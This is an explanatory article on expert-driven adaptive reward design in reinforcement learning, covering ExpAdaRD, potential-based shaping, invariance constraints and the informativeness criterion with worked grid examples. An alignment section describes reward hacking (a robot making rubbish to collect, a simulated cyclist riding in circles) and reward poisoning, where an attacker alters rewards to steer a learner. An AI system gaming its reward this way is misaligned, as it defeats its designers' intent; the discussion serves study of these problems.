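# Expert-driven adaptive reward design: how a teacher revises a learner's reward function during reinforcement learning

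## What it means for a teacher to revise a learner's reward

In expert-driven adaptive reward design, a teacher who knows the task changes a reinforcement learning agent's reward function during training. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The reward function, the rule that assigns these scores, usually stays the same throughout training. In adaptive design, the teacher looks at how the learner behaves now and picks the reward function that should help it most at that stage. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) presents the central example, a framework called ExpAdaRD, short for expert-driven explicable and adaptive reward design.

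### The basic concepts, on a small grid

Suppose a learner moves around a grid of three rows and three columns, starting in the bottom-left cell, with the top-right cell as its goal. Each cell is a *state* $s$, the learner's situation at one moment. In each state the learner chooses an *action* $a$: up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves the learner where it was. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; an untrained learner might give every direction a probability of one quarter. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is the number the learner receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In this example, the reward is 10 for the move that enters the goal, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move.

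A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. The *return* of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, $J = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, starting at $t = 0$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a learner that takes a shortest route of four moves gets a return of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[J \mid s_0 = s]$, is the average return of a learner that starts there and follows policy $\pi$. Under the best policy, the starting cell has a value of 7.29, the centre cell 9, and a cell next to the goal 10. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return of a learner that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse the action is than following the policy. A step left from the centre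 leads to a cell worth 8.1, so its action value is $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$ and its advantage under the best policy is $7.29 - 9 = -1.71$. A step up or right has an advantage of zero because both are optimal. The advantage is useful to a teacher because it measures the quality of a single action, while the return measures only that of a whole run.

### Why a reward paid only at the goal is slow to learn from

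The reward on this grid is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024; doctoral thesis, made public in March 2025) gives two reasons why this slows learning. First, a learner that has received only zeros has nothing to adjust its policy by, so it acts more or less at random until it happens to reach the goal. Second, when the reward comes after a long string of actions, it is hard to tell which of them earned it.

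The first difficulty grows quickly with the size of the grid. On the three-by-three grid, 6 of the 256 possible sequences of four moves are shortest routes, so a learner moving at random has about a 2 per cent chance of taking one. On a seven-by-seven grid, the shortest route has twelve moves and the chance is about 1 in 18,000. Longer routes also reach the goal, but they spread the credit over even more actions.

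In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) measured this delay by the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. They built a simple learning algorithm and proved that the experience it needs grows exponentially with the reward horizon. That experience also depends on how many states a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states. A huge task with prompt feedback can therefore be easier than a small one with late feedback. The proof covers only their own algorithm, though they also ran a brief experiment with Q-learning, a conventional method that estimates action values, and its results were consistent with the proof.

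A teacher can shorten the horizon because many different rewards share the same best policy. Suppose the teacher replaces the goal reward with a designed one that gives plus 1 for each move that brings the learner nearer to the goal and minus 1 for any other move. The shortest routes are still best, and the learner can now tell a good action from a bad one after a single move.

But this reward fails if the teacher makes the small mistake of keeping the plus 1 and dropping the penalty, so that other moves earn nothing. A learner next to the goal then gets 1 for stepping in, which ends the run, but a discounted total of about 4.7 for stepping away and back forever. As it gets better at collecting this reward, it will avoid the goal more consistently. The teacher's freedom therefore needs a limit, such as an *invariance constraint*, which requires that any policy that is best under the designed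 reward also be best under the original.

### The loop

Devidze and colleagues start from an original reward $\overline{R}$, which defines the task, and a *target policy* $\pi^T$, a good or optimal policy that the teacher already knows. Training then runs in rounds:

1. The teacher examines the learner's current policy and picks, from the rewards the constraints allow, the one that promises to improve that policy most.
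2. The learner updates its policy using the designed reward.
3. Both repeat, starting from the updated policy.

In round $k$, the teacher chooses $R_k$ as the reward $R$ in $\mathcal{R}$ with the highest score $I(R; \pi_{k-1})$, and the learner then computes $\pi_k = L(\pi_{k-1}, R_k)$. Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of allowed rewards, $L$ is the learner's training algorithm, and $I$ is the *informativeness criterion*, a number that estimates how much a reward will help. The score also depends on $\overline{R}$ and $\pi^T$, but those stay the same from round to round. The design is adaptive because $I$ depends on $\pi_{k-1}$.

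In every round, performance means how well the learner does on the original reward. On the grid, a learner has improved only if it reaches the goal more often or sooner, no matter how much designed reward it collects.

Sometimes the teacher should give the learner the best possible reward at the start and leave it alone. Devidze notes that potential-based shaping, a classical technique that adds to the reward the change in a score attached to each state, can cut the delay until the best action is simply the one with the highest immediate reward, which makes learning trivial. But the resulting reward has a separate number for most states, so no person can easily read or check it. The case for revision therefore depends heavily on *structural constraints*, limits on the form of the reward that keep it readable. If the teacher may reward moves in only two cells of the grid, the best choice of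 cells changes as the learner improves, because rewards in the starting corner no longer help once the learner can find its way out.

Even when the teacher already has the target policy, a human learner still has to be trained, because nobody can copy a policy into a person. The motivating cases in the thesis include people working through educational games, training simulators and programming exercises. The case for training is weaker for software, which can often imitate the target policy directly. Here Devidze points to complex robotics tasks, where designers already write the reward as a structure of subgoals and need to be able to debug it.

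### Three things that look similar

An expert teacher can also design a reward without ever revising it. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents ExpRD, a non-adaptive framework that balances the speed of learning against the sparseness of the reward. The teacher solves the design problem once, before training, using a criterion that ignores the learner's policy, so two learners with quite different weaknesses get the same reward.

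*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, calls a reward dynamic only if someone or something changes the reward rule itself after learning has begun. A fixed rule can look adaptive because the rewards it gives vary during a run. For example, a rule might reward the learner for picking up a key and, once the learner holds the key, for reaching a door, without anyone having revised the rule.

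A learner can also design its own reward. In ExploRS, a framework Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla presented in 2022, the learner alternates between improving its policy and learning an extra reward for itself, with bonuses for exploration. The reward adapts during training, but no expert revises it, so ExploRS suits tasks for which nobody has a good policy to steer the learner towards. Devidze concedes that the distinction between expert-driven and self-designed rewards is less clear when a teacher has very little knowledge to contribute.

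Adaptive reward design is easily confused with revising the reward between training runs. Engineers often train a learner to the end, find that it has learned the wrong thing, rewrite the reward and start again from scratch. Some systems in which a language model writes the reward work the same way. The reward improves over the project, but each learner trains on only one version of it, and the engineers discard the finished policy after each run. In adaptive design, the same learner continues training through every revision. It keeps what it has learned, which is the attraction, but it also keeps estimates it formed under earlier rewards. Bahrpeyma finds little direct theoretical guidance on how a changing reward interacts with these old estimates. Revising the reward between runs avoids the problem because each run has a fixed objective.

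Terminology in this area is loose. Bahrpeyma uses "dynamic reward shaping" only for methods that keep the original reward and add a changing term to it, and places methods that substitute a new reward in a neighbouring class. The difference matters because the classical theorems on preserving the best policy concern added terms. ExpAdaRD replaces the original reward with the designed one, so it needs its own invariance constraint to preserve the best policy.

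### From animal training to Devidze's thesis

The idea came from psychology. In 1943, B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding it, by hand, for closer and closer approximations. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* traces the first printed use of the word "shaping" to a 1951 article in which Skinner explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once the dog does this often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line. The trainer therefore changes what earns food according to what the dog can already do, which is the principle of adaptive reward design. Peterson suspects that Skinner had never trained a dog this way when he wrote the article. *LOOK* magazine asked for proof, and in 1952 it published photographs of a Dalmatian named Agnes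 that Skinner had taught to run up a wall in twenty minutes.

Robot researchers borrowed the word "shaping" in the 1990s, but often without the practice of gradually raising the standard for reward. Laud and DeJong observed in 2003 that designers often fixed shaping rewards before the learner had any experience of its environment. However, Mataric trained a foraging robot with successive levels of shaping in 1994, and Laud and DeJong themselves had tried giving a walking robot rewards that depended partly on early observations.

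In the best-known failure from those years, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist in 1998 for progress towards a goal. As Bahrpeyma recounts, it learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly, which is the same problem as in the unpenalised grid. This failure prompted Ng, Harada and Russell to work out in 1999 which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Their theory of safe shaping covered only rewards that stay fixed during learning.

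Devidze's work at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken returned to Skinner's procedure in three stages, which the thesis combines. ExpRD (2021) fixed the reward in advance, ExploRS (2022) let the reward change but had no teacher, and ExpAdaRD (2024) had a teacher who revised the reward.

### Why alignment researchers take an interest

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In reinforcement learning, designers convey that intent through the reward, and anything they leave out of the reward does not reach the learner. Devidze repeats a textbook example in which a robot that earns reward for collecting rubbish may learn to make more rubbish to collect. The usual name for this is *reward hacking*.

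A teacher who can revise the reward during training can notice the bicycle circling and stop rewarding it for that. But each revision can also introduce a fault. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists both shaping and trial-and-error reward design as sources of misalignment. Faults can also be deliberate. In *reward poisoning*, an attacker alters the reward so that the learner adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing, and Devidze acknowledges that ExpRD builds on optimisation methods from that literature. The attacker wants the smallest change that achieves this, while the teacher wants fast learning, but both steer the learner towards a policy that someone else has picked. Devidze gives this as one reason for insisting on rewards simple enough for a person to verify.

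ExpAdaRD cannot correct a mistake in the original reward. It treats that reward as correct, and its revisions change only how quickly the learner learns to score well on it. For example, if the original reward is for collecting rubbish, even a perfect teacher will train a robot to drop litter so that it can collect more, and the robot will learn to do this sooner than it would have without the teacher.

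## Choosing which rewards the teacher may set

Before training starts, a teacher using ExpAdaRD needs three things:

- the original reward $\overline{R}$
- a target policy $\pi^T$, with its advantage for every action in every state
- a set $\mathcal{R}$ of allowed rewards, from which every revision must come

The advantages are the hardest to obtain, because the teacher has to know where each action leads and what return the target policy would get from there. A grid of 49 cells with four actions requires 196 values, and a walking robot may require more than anyone can compute.

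Choosing the set of allowed rewards takes the most care. In every round, the teacher searches this set for the reward expected to produce the fastest learning. If the set includes rewards that lead the learner away from the task, the teacher may well pick one.

### Paying for progress without paying for circles

A sensible-looking reward led the simulated cyclist of Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) to ride in circles. The cyclist earned extra reward on the half of each lap that brought it nearer to the goal and received no penalty on the half that took it away.

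Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy (1999) was to charge the learner for leaving a good position as well as paying it for arriving. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to the original reward the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from $s$ to $s'$. This is *potential-based shaping*.

On the three-by-three grid, let the potential of a cell be 5 minus its distance from the goal in moves. The goal itself has potential 0, because the run ends there. A shortest route from the starting corner passes through potentials of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its four moves earn extra rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −4. The discounted total is

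$$0.8 + 0.9(0.7) + 0.81(0.6) + 0.729(-4) = -1,$$

which is minus the potential of the starting cell. This is no coincidence. Each potential appears once as payment for arriving and once as a charge for leaving, and after discounting the two cancel. Over $n$ moves, the sum collapses, or *telescopes*, to its two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

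Suppose a learner is next to the goal, where the potential is 4. If it steps away and back, it earns shaping rewards of −1.3 and then 0.6, a discounted total of −0.76. Repeating this forever gives a discounted total of −4, the same shaping reward as stepping straight into the goal. Shaping therefore favors neither circling nor finishing, so the original reward of 10 determines which is better. Bahrpeyma corrects a common overstatement by noting that single moves in a loop can still earn positive shaping reward, like the 0.6 above, even though looping gains no advantage in the discounted total.

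If the goal's potential were 5 instead of 0, the last move would earn 0.5 instead of −4. This is harmless on a grid with one exit, but if a run can end in several places, a learner might choose the exit with the highest potential over the one with the best original reward.

With that condition in place, shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that among rewards added to single moves, essentially only potential-based terms preserve the optimal policy in every environment. A designer who knows the environment can use others.

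The most helpful potential is the optimal value function. The shaped reward for an action then equals its advantage under the optimal policy. A step left from the centre of the grid immediately earns −1.71, and a step up or right earns 0. This shaping makes learning trivial, but the rewards are hard to interpret.

### What survives when the potential changes

Ng and colleagues assumed that the potential stays the same throughout learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the result to a potential that changes from step to step. If $\Phi_k$ is the version in force at step $k$, the added reward is

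$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

The shaping reward for each move is the new potential of the state the learner enters minus the old potential of the state it leaves. The next move subtracts exactly the potential that was added on arrival, so the sum still telescopes.

Suppose the learner moves to the centre of the grid just as the teacher raises the centre's potential from 3 to 5. With the correct pairing, the learner receives $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ on arrival. It loses 5 on leaving, which is also worth 4.5 after one more step of discounting, so the two amounts cancel. If the teacher instead uses a single version of the potential for both ends of each move, the learner receives $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ on arrival and still loses 4.5 later. The net loss of 1.8 arises only because the learner was in the centre when the revision came. Amounts that fail to cancel in this way depend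 on where the learner was at each revision, so they can change which policy is best. The same problem occurs when a program recomputes the rewards of stored rollouts and updates only one end of each move.

Devlin and Kudenko's theorem requires bounded potentials and, in tasks that end, a fixed potential at the end of the run. It guarantees only that the best policies stay the same, so a badly chosen sequence of potentials can meet these conditions and still slow the learner down.

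### Advice that changed the best policy

Most people would find it hard to express advice as a potential, and much easier to say "reward moves to the right". *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to translate any such advice into a potential automatically while keeping the guarantee.

In their method, the learner maintains a second set of value estimates, $\Phi(s,a)$, trained on the advice with its sign reversed. These estimates serve as a changing potential. They settle where

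$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')],$$

and rearranging this gives $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')] - \Phi(s,a) = R^{\text{advice}}(s,a)$. On average, the shaping reward therefore ends up equal to the advice, as the designers intended.

We should also be suspicious of this equality, because adding arbitrary advice to the reward is what misled the cyclist. Suppose an adviser on the small grid gives 1 for every move left. A learner in the starting corner can push against the left wall forever and collect a discounted total of 10, while the shortest route to the goal is worth 7.29.

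Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the argument. When the potential depends only on the state, the term left over from the telescoping sum is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice between them. Here the potential also depends on the action, so the leftover term differs between actions and the learner must add it back before choosing. Harutyunyan and colleagues took this term to be the *initial* potential, set it to zero, and concluded that there was nothing to add back. But for a learner choosing at step $t$, the sum starts at step $t$, so the leftover term is the *current* potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$, which is no longer zero once the learner has learned from any advice.

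The original experiments could not have exposed this because they used only good advice. In one, the learner had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice rewarded moves right and down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the test and also found that the advice sped up learning.

They then corrected the method by adding the missing term. Advice could no longer change which policy was best, but good advice no longer helped. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the learner's choice of actions towards the advice, gradually reducing the bias to zero during training. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the learner still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

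Adaptive teaching also complicates matters because the teacher chooses each reward by looking at the learner's policy. Bahrpeyma treats potentials that depend on the policy as a separate case. The time-indexed theorem then applies only to an enlarged problem, whose "state" includes the learner's internal workings as well as its position. That problem is huge and differs from one learner to the next. Bahrpeyma concludes that invariance in the original task does not follow and that nobody should claim it. The grid example shows why, since the potential of the starting cell is left over after each run, and that amount now depends on how the learner behaved in earlier runs.

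### ExpAdaRD's condition on every reward

ExpAdaRD does without potentials. Devidze and colleagues require every designed reward $R$ to satisfy an inequality for every state and action:

$$Q_R^{\pi^T}(s,a) - V_R^{\pi^T}(s) \;\le\; Q_{\overline{R}}^{\pi^T}(s,a) - V_{\overline{R}}^{\pi^T}(s).$$

Both sides are advantages over the target policy, the left under the designed reward and the right under the original. An action that is worse than the target policy in the original task must therefore be at least as much worse under the designed reward. If the target policy is optimal for the original reward, three things follow:

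- **The target policy is also optimal for the designed reward.** No action has a positive advantage over an optimal policy, so the right-hand side is never above zero. Neither, then, is the left.
- **Every policy that is optimal for the designed reward is optimal for the original.** Such a policy uses only actions whose designed advantage is zero. The original advantage of these actions lies between that zero and its own upper limit of zero, so it is zero too.
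- **The original reward is itself allowed.** It satisfies the inequality with both sides equal, so the set is never empty, at least before the teacher adds other constraints.

In the small grid, the inequality is restrictive enough to exclude the reward from the previous section that gives 1 for a move towards the goal and 0 otherwise. For a learner next to the goal, a step away has an original advantage of −1.9 but a designed advantage of +0.71.

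The condition also excludes the version that gives +1 and −1, even though the shortest routes are best under that reward. A step left from the centre is then only 0.46 worse than the target policy, but the inequality requires a difference of at least 1.71. Rewards of +7 and −7 would satisfy it. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, though it is sufficient to protect the best policy.

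In another respect, it is looser than potential-based shaping, which keeps every optimal policy optimal. For example, up and right are equally good from the centre of the grid. If the target policy goes up, the teacher may penalise going right. The learner then has fewer good routes, but the one it finds will still be a shortest route.

The right-hand side contains only the original reward and the target policy, and neither changes during training. Whether a revised reward meets the condition therefore doesn't depend on the other revisions. Terms from successive versions don't have to cancel, so the teacher can revise the reward as often as they like, in any order, and can base each choice on the learner's policy. This is the main advantage over time-indexed potentials, where one mismatched version invalidates the argument.

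The inequality constrains which policies are optimal under each reward. In practice, the learner trains on each reward only briefly and never reaches that reward's optimum before the next revision, and the inequality does not guarantee that it eventually will. Devidze also warns that invariance might not hold when a neural network represents the policy, because such a network cannot adjust its behavior in each state independently. In the thesis's test of fixed rewards on such a learner, however, all four designed rewards still sped up learning substantially.

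### Rewards a person can read

The second set of conditions limits the form of the reward. Devidze and colleagues write the reward as $R_\phi(s,a) = \langle \phi, f(s,a)\rangle$, where $f$ marks which group a state and action belong to and $\phi$ lists the values the teacher may set.

One of their two test environments is a grid of four rooms with the goal in a corner. They divide it into ten regions, and the teacher sets one value for each action in each region. That makes 40 numbers, few enough to read on one page.

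The other environment is a corridor in which the learner must pick up a key before going to the goal. The reward depends on a tree that sorts states by whether the learner has the key and whether it is at the key's or the goal's location. The tree has five nodes and the learner has three actions, so the teacher sets 15 values.

Structure and invariance can conflict. If two neighbouring cells share a region, "up" must have the same value in both, even if it leads through a doorway from one and into a dead end from the other. Yet the inequality must hold in each cell, so if the regions are too coarse, there might be no allowed reward. In the four rooms, the goal cell is its own region, so the original reward, which is given only there, fits the structure and at least one reward is always allowed.

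Coarse regions also give the teacher a reason to revise the rewards, because the most useful reward for a region depends on which of its cells the learner currently visits.

### ExpRD: what a sparse reward costs

ExpRD, the non-adaptive predecessor from 2021, measures readability more simply, by counting the states that have a nonzero reward. The designer limits this number to, say, five states besides the goal. The program adds states one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a fixed informativeness score, subject to an invariance condition much like the one above.

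Devidze and colleagues tested it on a version of the four rooms with 49 cells, using Q-learning and averaging over 40 runs. The thesis reports how many episodes, or training runs from start to finish, the learner needed to reach a given share of the total expected reward:

| Reward | States with reward | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
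| Potential-based, optimal values | 49 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Hand-crafted | 6 | 1,010 | never | never |
| ExpRD, same hand-picked states | 6 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, budget of 3 | 4 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, budget of 5 | 6 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, all states | 49 | 9 | 48 | 90 |

With five extra states, ExpRD cut the time to reach 95 per cent by a factor of 25. But the potential-based reward was another 55 times faster, because ExpRD keeps its reward sparse.

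The hand-crafted reward gave +1 for a best action and -1 for any other in five sensible states, including the doorways. It broke the invariance condition, and the learner never reached even 75 per cent. When ExpRD chose the values for the same states, the learner reached 75 per cent, though the last part of learning was nearly as slow as with the original reward. ExpRD did much better when it picked the states itself, and it too picked the doorways.

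The informativeness score only roughly predicts learning speed. The potential-based reward and the all-states version of ExpRD both reached the maximum score, but one took 15 episodes and the other took 90.

For larger tasks, ExpRD first merges similar states and designs the reward for the simplified task. Devidze proves that a policy which is optimal under the resulting reward loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

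in value, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ measure how much the merged states differ in reward and in where actions lead, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The proof also assumes that merging barely distorts the environment's dynamics. With the experiments' own values, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $R_{\max} = 10$, the second term is 38,000 times $\epsilon_T$. Since no run can earn more than 10, the bound says nothing useful unless the merged states behave almost identically. The experiments are better evidence. In a continuous version of the key corridor, the learner failed with the original reward but learned well with ExpRD's, which gave a large reward for picking up the key.

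### Why not hand over the target policy?

All of this assumes that the teacher already knows a good policy. Such a teacher could give the learner that policy, or let the learner copy it, without using a reward at all. There are four replies to this objection, of differing strength.

Human pupils are the most convincing case for teaching through rewards, because they cannot copy a policy directly. But a tutor can also show or tell a pupil what to do, so this case depends on evidence that rewards teach better than demonstrations. ExpAdaRD's experiments cannot provide that evidence because all the learners were programs. The framework also requires the learner's current policy, given as a probability for every action in every state. The teacher can read these probabilities from a program, but someone would have to estimate a human pupil's from behaviour.

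Sometimes a teacher can influence a learner only through rewards, for example when the teacher controls a task's scoring but cannot access the learner's code. This is a good reason to design a reward but a weak reason to revise it, because a teacher who can choose any reward can set it equal to the advantages of the best policy, which effectively gives the learner that policy. In the four-rooms environment, this approach took 15 episodes and no revisions.

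The case for revision therefore depends on readability. A person can check one simple reward, such as ExpRD's, but would have to check every version an adaptive teacher produces. In the main experiments, ExpAdaRD's teacher revised the reward every five rounds, so it had produced 40,000 versions by round 200,000. Each is simple, but nobody would read them all, so an inspector would have to rely on the constraints, which hold for every version, and look at a sample.

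The target policy may be only adequate, and a learner that copies it would then inherit its faults. Devidze and colleagues note that their convergence result also holds for a weak target, provided that the policy of taking the action with the highest advantage over the target in each state is nearly optimal.

This requirement is mild, because even a poor target policy can be useful if the teacher knows how much better or worse each action is than following that policy. On the small grid, suppose the target policy moves at random. A learner that copies it gets an average return of 2.04 from the starting corner. But in every cell, the action with the highest advantage over random movement is a step towards the goal, so a learner that always takes that action gets 7.29, the highest possible return.

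This reply does not combine well with the invariance condition. The convergence result assumes that only the size of the teacher's rewards is limited, and the inequality's guarantees assume an optimal target policy. Suppose the target policy takes a detour, stepping left from the centre before going round to the goal. Stepping right then has an advantage of +1.71 over the detour. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so the teacher may give that better step a large penalty, which would make the detour optimal under the designed reward. The constraint no longer prevents this, although a teacher who scores rewards sensibly has no reason to do it.

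A software learner could also copy the adequate policy first and then improve on it by training on the original reward. The experiments did not include this alternative.

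## Scoring a reward against the learner's current policy

The constraints rule out harmful rewards but still leave a huge number of others. ExpAdaRD's teacher chooses among the remaining rewards using the informativeness criterion, which scores each one against the learner's current policy.

### How good will the learner be after one update?

The obvious way to judge a candidate reward is to ask how good the learner will be after one update on it. Devidze and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels. On the lower level, the learner uses the reward $R_\phi$ to adjust the parameters $\theta$ of its policy. On the upper level, the teacher adjusts the reward's values $\phi$ to make the resulting policy as good as possible:

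$$I_L(R_\phi) = J\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}(\phi)}\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}}(\phi) = L(\theta, R_\phi).$$

Here $J$ compares a policy with the target policy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu^T(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A^T(s,a).$$

$A^T(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ over the target policy in the original task, and $\mu^T(s)$ is how often the target policy visits $s$. If the target is optimal, a learner that matches it scores 0, and any mistake in a state the target visits lowers the score.

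$J$ is already an approximation. The performance difference lemma compares two policies exactly, weighting each state by how often the *new* policy visits it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) splits the lemma into a main term that uses the old policy's visits and a remainder that accounts for the change in visits. $J$ keeps only the main term, with the target policy as the old policy. On the small grid, a target policy that goes up twice and then right twice never enters the centre or three of the other cells, so $J$ does not count any mistakes the learner makes there. The problem is smaller in the published experiments, where 5 or 10 per cent of moves are random and occasionally take the target policy off its route.

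Even with this simpler measure, answering the two-level question directly requires the teacher to have the learner's exact training algorithm and run a trial update for every candidate reward. In the four-rooms task, the reward has 40 adjustable values. Changing them one at a time to find out which way to move each would take 41 trial updates, and the answer would hold only for a small step, after which the teacher would have to start the search again. With a human pupil, the teacher could not undo a trial.

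### From trial updates to a formula

Devidze and colleagues avoid the trials by working out on paper what one update does to a very simple learner. This learner keeps a table with one preference $\theta(s,a)$ for every state and action, and turns the preferences into probabilities with the *softmax* rule,

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}.$$

The learner then takes one *policy-gradient* step with step size $\alpha$, changing its preferences in the direction that raises its expected designed reward fastest. It evaluates each action by $Q_{R,h}(s,a)$, the expected discounted designed reward over a limited horizon $h$.

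The derivation starts with the chain rule. A change in the reward changes the updated preferences, which in turn change the performance:

$$\nabla_\phi I_L = \nabla_\phi\,\theta_{\text{new}}(\phi)\cdot \nabla_\theta J\,\big|_{\theta_{\text{new}}}.$$

The second factor requires the slope of $J$ at preferences the learner does not have yet, so Devidze and colleagues use the slope at the current preferences instead. They assume the slope changes smoothly, so the difference between the two slopes is at most proportional to the distance the learner moves. Since the first factor already contains $\alpha$, the resulting error is of order $\alpha^2$. This error is negligible for a small step, but a large step can make the formula misleading.

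Both factors now have simple forms. Under the softmax rule, the policy-gradient step changes each preference by

$$\theta_{\text{new}}(s,a) - \theta(s,a) = \alpha\,\mu^L(s)\,\pi^L(a\mid s)\,A_{R,h}(s,a),$$

where $\mu^L(s)$ is how often the learner visits the state and $A_{R,h}(s,a)$ is how much more designed reward the action brings than the learner's average there. The same algebra gives the effect of a preference on performance:

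$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(s,a)} = \mu^T(s)\,\pi^L(a\mid s)\,\big[A^T(s,a) - A^T(s,\pi^L)\big].$$

$A^T(s,\pi^L)$ is the average of $A^T$ over the actions the learner takes in that state. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all states and actions gives the criterion:

$$I_h(R) = \sum_s \mu^T(s)\,\mu^L(s)\sum_a \pi^L(a\mid s)^2\,\big[A^T(s,a) - A^T(s,\pi^L)\big]\,A_{R,h}(s,a).$$

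Proposition 1 of the paper states this result for the gradient of $I_L$. For the score itself, $I_L \approx \alpha I_h + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the learner's performance before the update. Neither $\alpha$ nor $\kappa$ depends on the reward, so the teacher can drop both when comparing candidates.

The teacher can now score a reward without running the learner's algorithm, or even knowing it. But the formula from Devidze and colleagues still assumes a learner that has a separate preference for each state and action and uses the exact gradient. The learner in their experiments uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that estimates the gradient from sampled runs. It also stores its preferences in a table, so the assumptions fit it fairly well. They fit a neural network much less well, since one update changes the policy in many states at once.

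### The one-step version

In practice, Devidze and colleagues use the criterion with $h = 1$, which counts only the immediate reward:

$$I_{1}(R) = \sum_s \mu^T(s)\,\mu^L(s)\sum_a \pi^L(a\mid s)^2\,\big[A^T(s,a) - A^T(s,\pi^L)\big]\,\big[R(s,a) - R(s,\pi^L)\big].$$

(The label is off by one. The paper defines $Q_{R,h}$ as a sum from step 0 to step $h$, so $h = 1$ ought to include two rewards.)

A reward function scores well if it gives higher-than-average rewards to actions that are better than the learner's average. Actions count more if the learner takes them often and if they occur in states that both policies often visit.

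The first bracket makes the criterion adaptive by comparing an action with what the learner does now. An action well below the target's standard still counts as good if the learner usually does worse. As the learner improves, its average rises and the same action starts to count as bad. The second bracket is the designed reward for the action minus the learner's average reward in that state, so adding the same amount to every action's reward in that state leaves the score unchanged.

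The probability is squared because a learner that takes an action more often changes its preference for that action faster, and each change also has a larger effect on its performance. With only one factor of $\pi^L$, the inner sum would be the covariance between the advantages and the designed rewards. Russo finds such a covariance for a different kind of learner, which imitates the actions from its own successful runs. When a proxy replaces the true definition of success, the gain depends on how strongly the proxy's advantages correlate with the true ones and on how much the proxy's success rate varies between actions.

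Once the teacher knows both policies, everything in the formula except $R$ is a fixed number. Since $R_\phi(s,a) = \langle\phi, f(s,a)\rangle$, the score is a weighted sum of the adjustable values $\phi$. The invariance constraint is also linear, because the value of a fixed target policy is a weighted sum of the rewards along its routes. A cap on the size of each reward adds more linear constraints. Maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

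Without the cap, there might be no best reward, because if the target policy is optimal, doubling an allowed reward gives another allowed reward with twice the score. With the cap, a linear program always has a solution at a corner of the allowed region, where enough constraints hold exactly to determine every reward value. This helps explain why ExpAdaRD quickly assigned rewards of large magnitude in the experiments. It also means that a tiny change in the learner's policy can move the solution to a different corner, making the designed reward change abruptly.

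### Looking further ahead

A longer horizon credits an action for later rewards. For example, suppose a learner moves at random and receives the original reward of 10 for entering the goal. In the centre of the small grid, none of its four actions earns anything immediately, so the original reward scores zero there under the one-step criterion. When two rewards are counted, a step up or right is worth $0.9 \times 0.25 \times 10 = 2.25$, because it leads to a cell from which a random move enters the goal with probability one quarter. A step left or down is still worth nothing. The average is 1.125, so a step up or right is 1.125 better than average and a step left or down is 1.125 worse.

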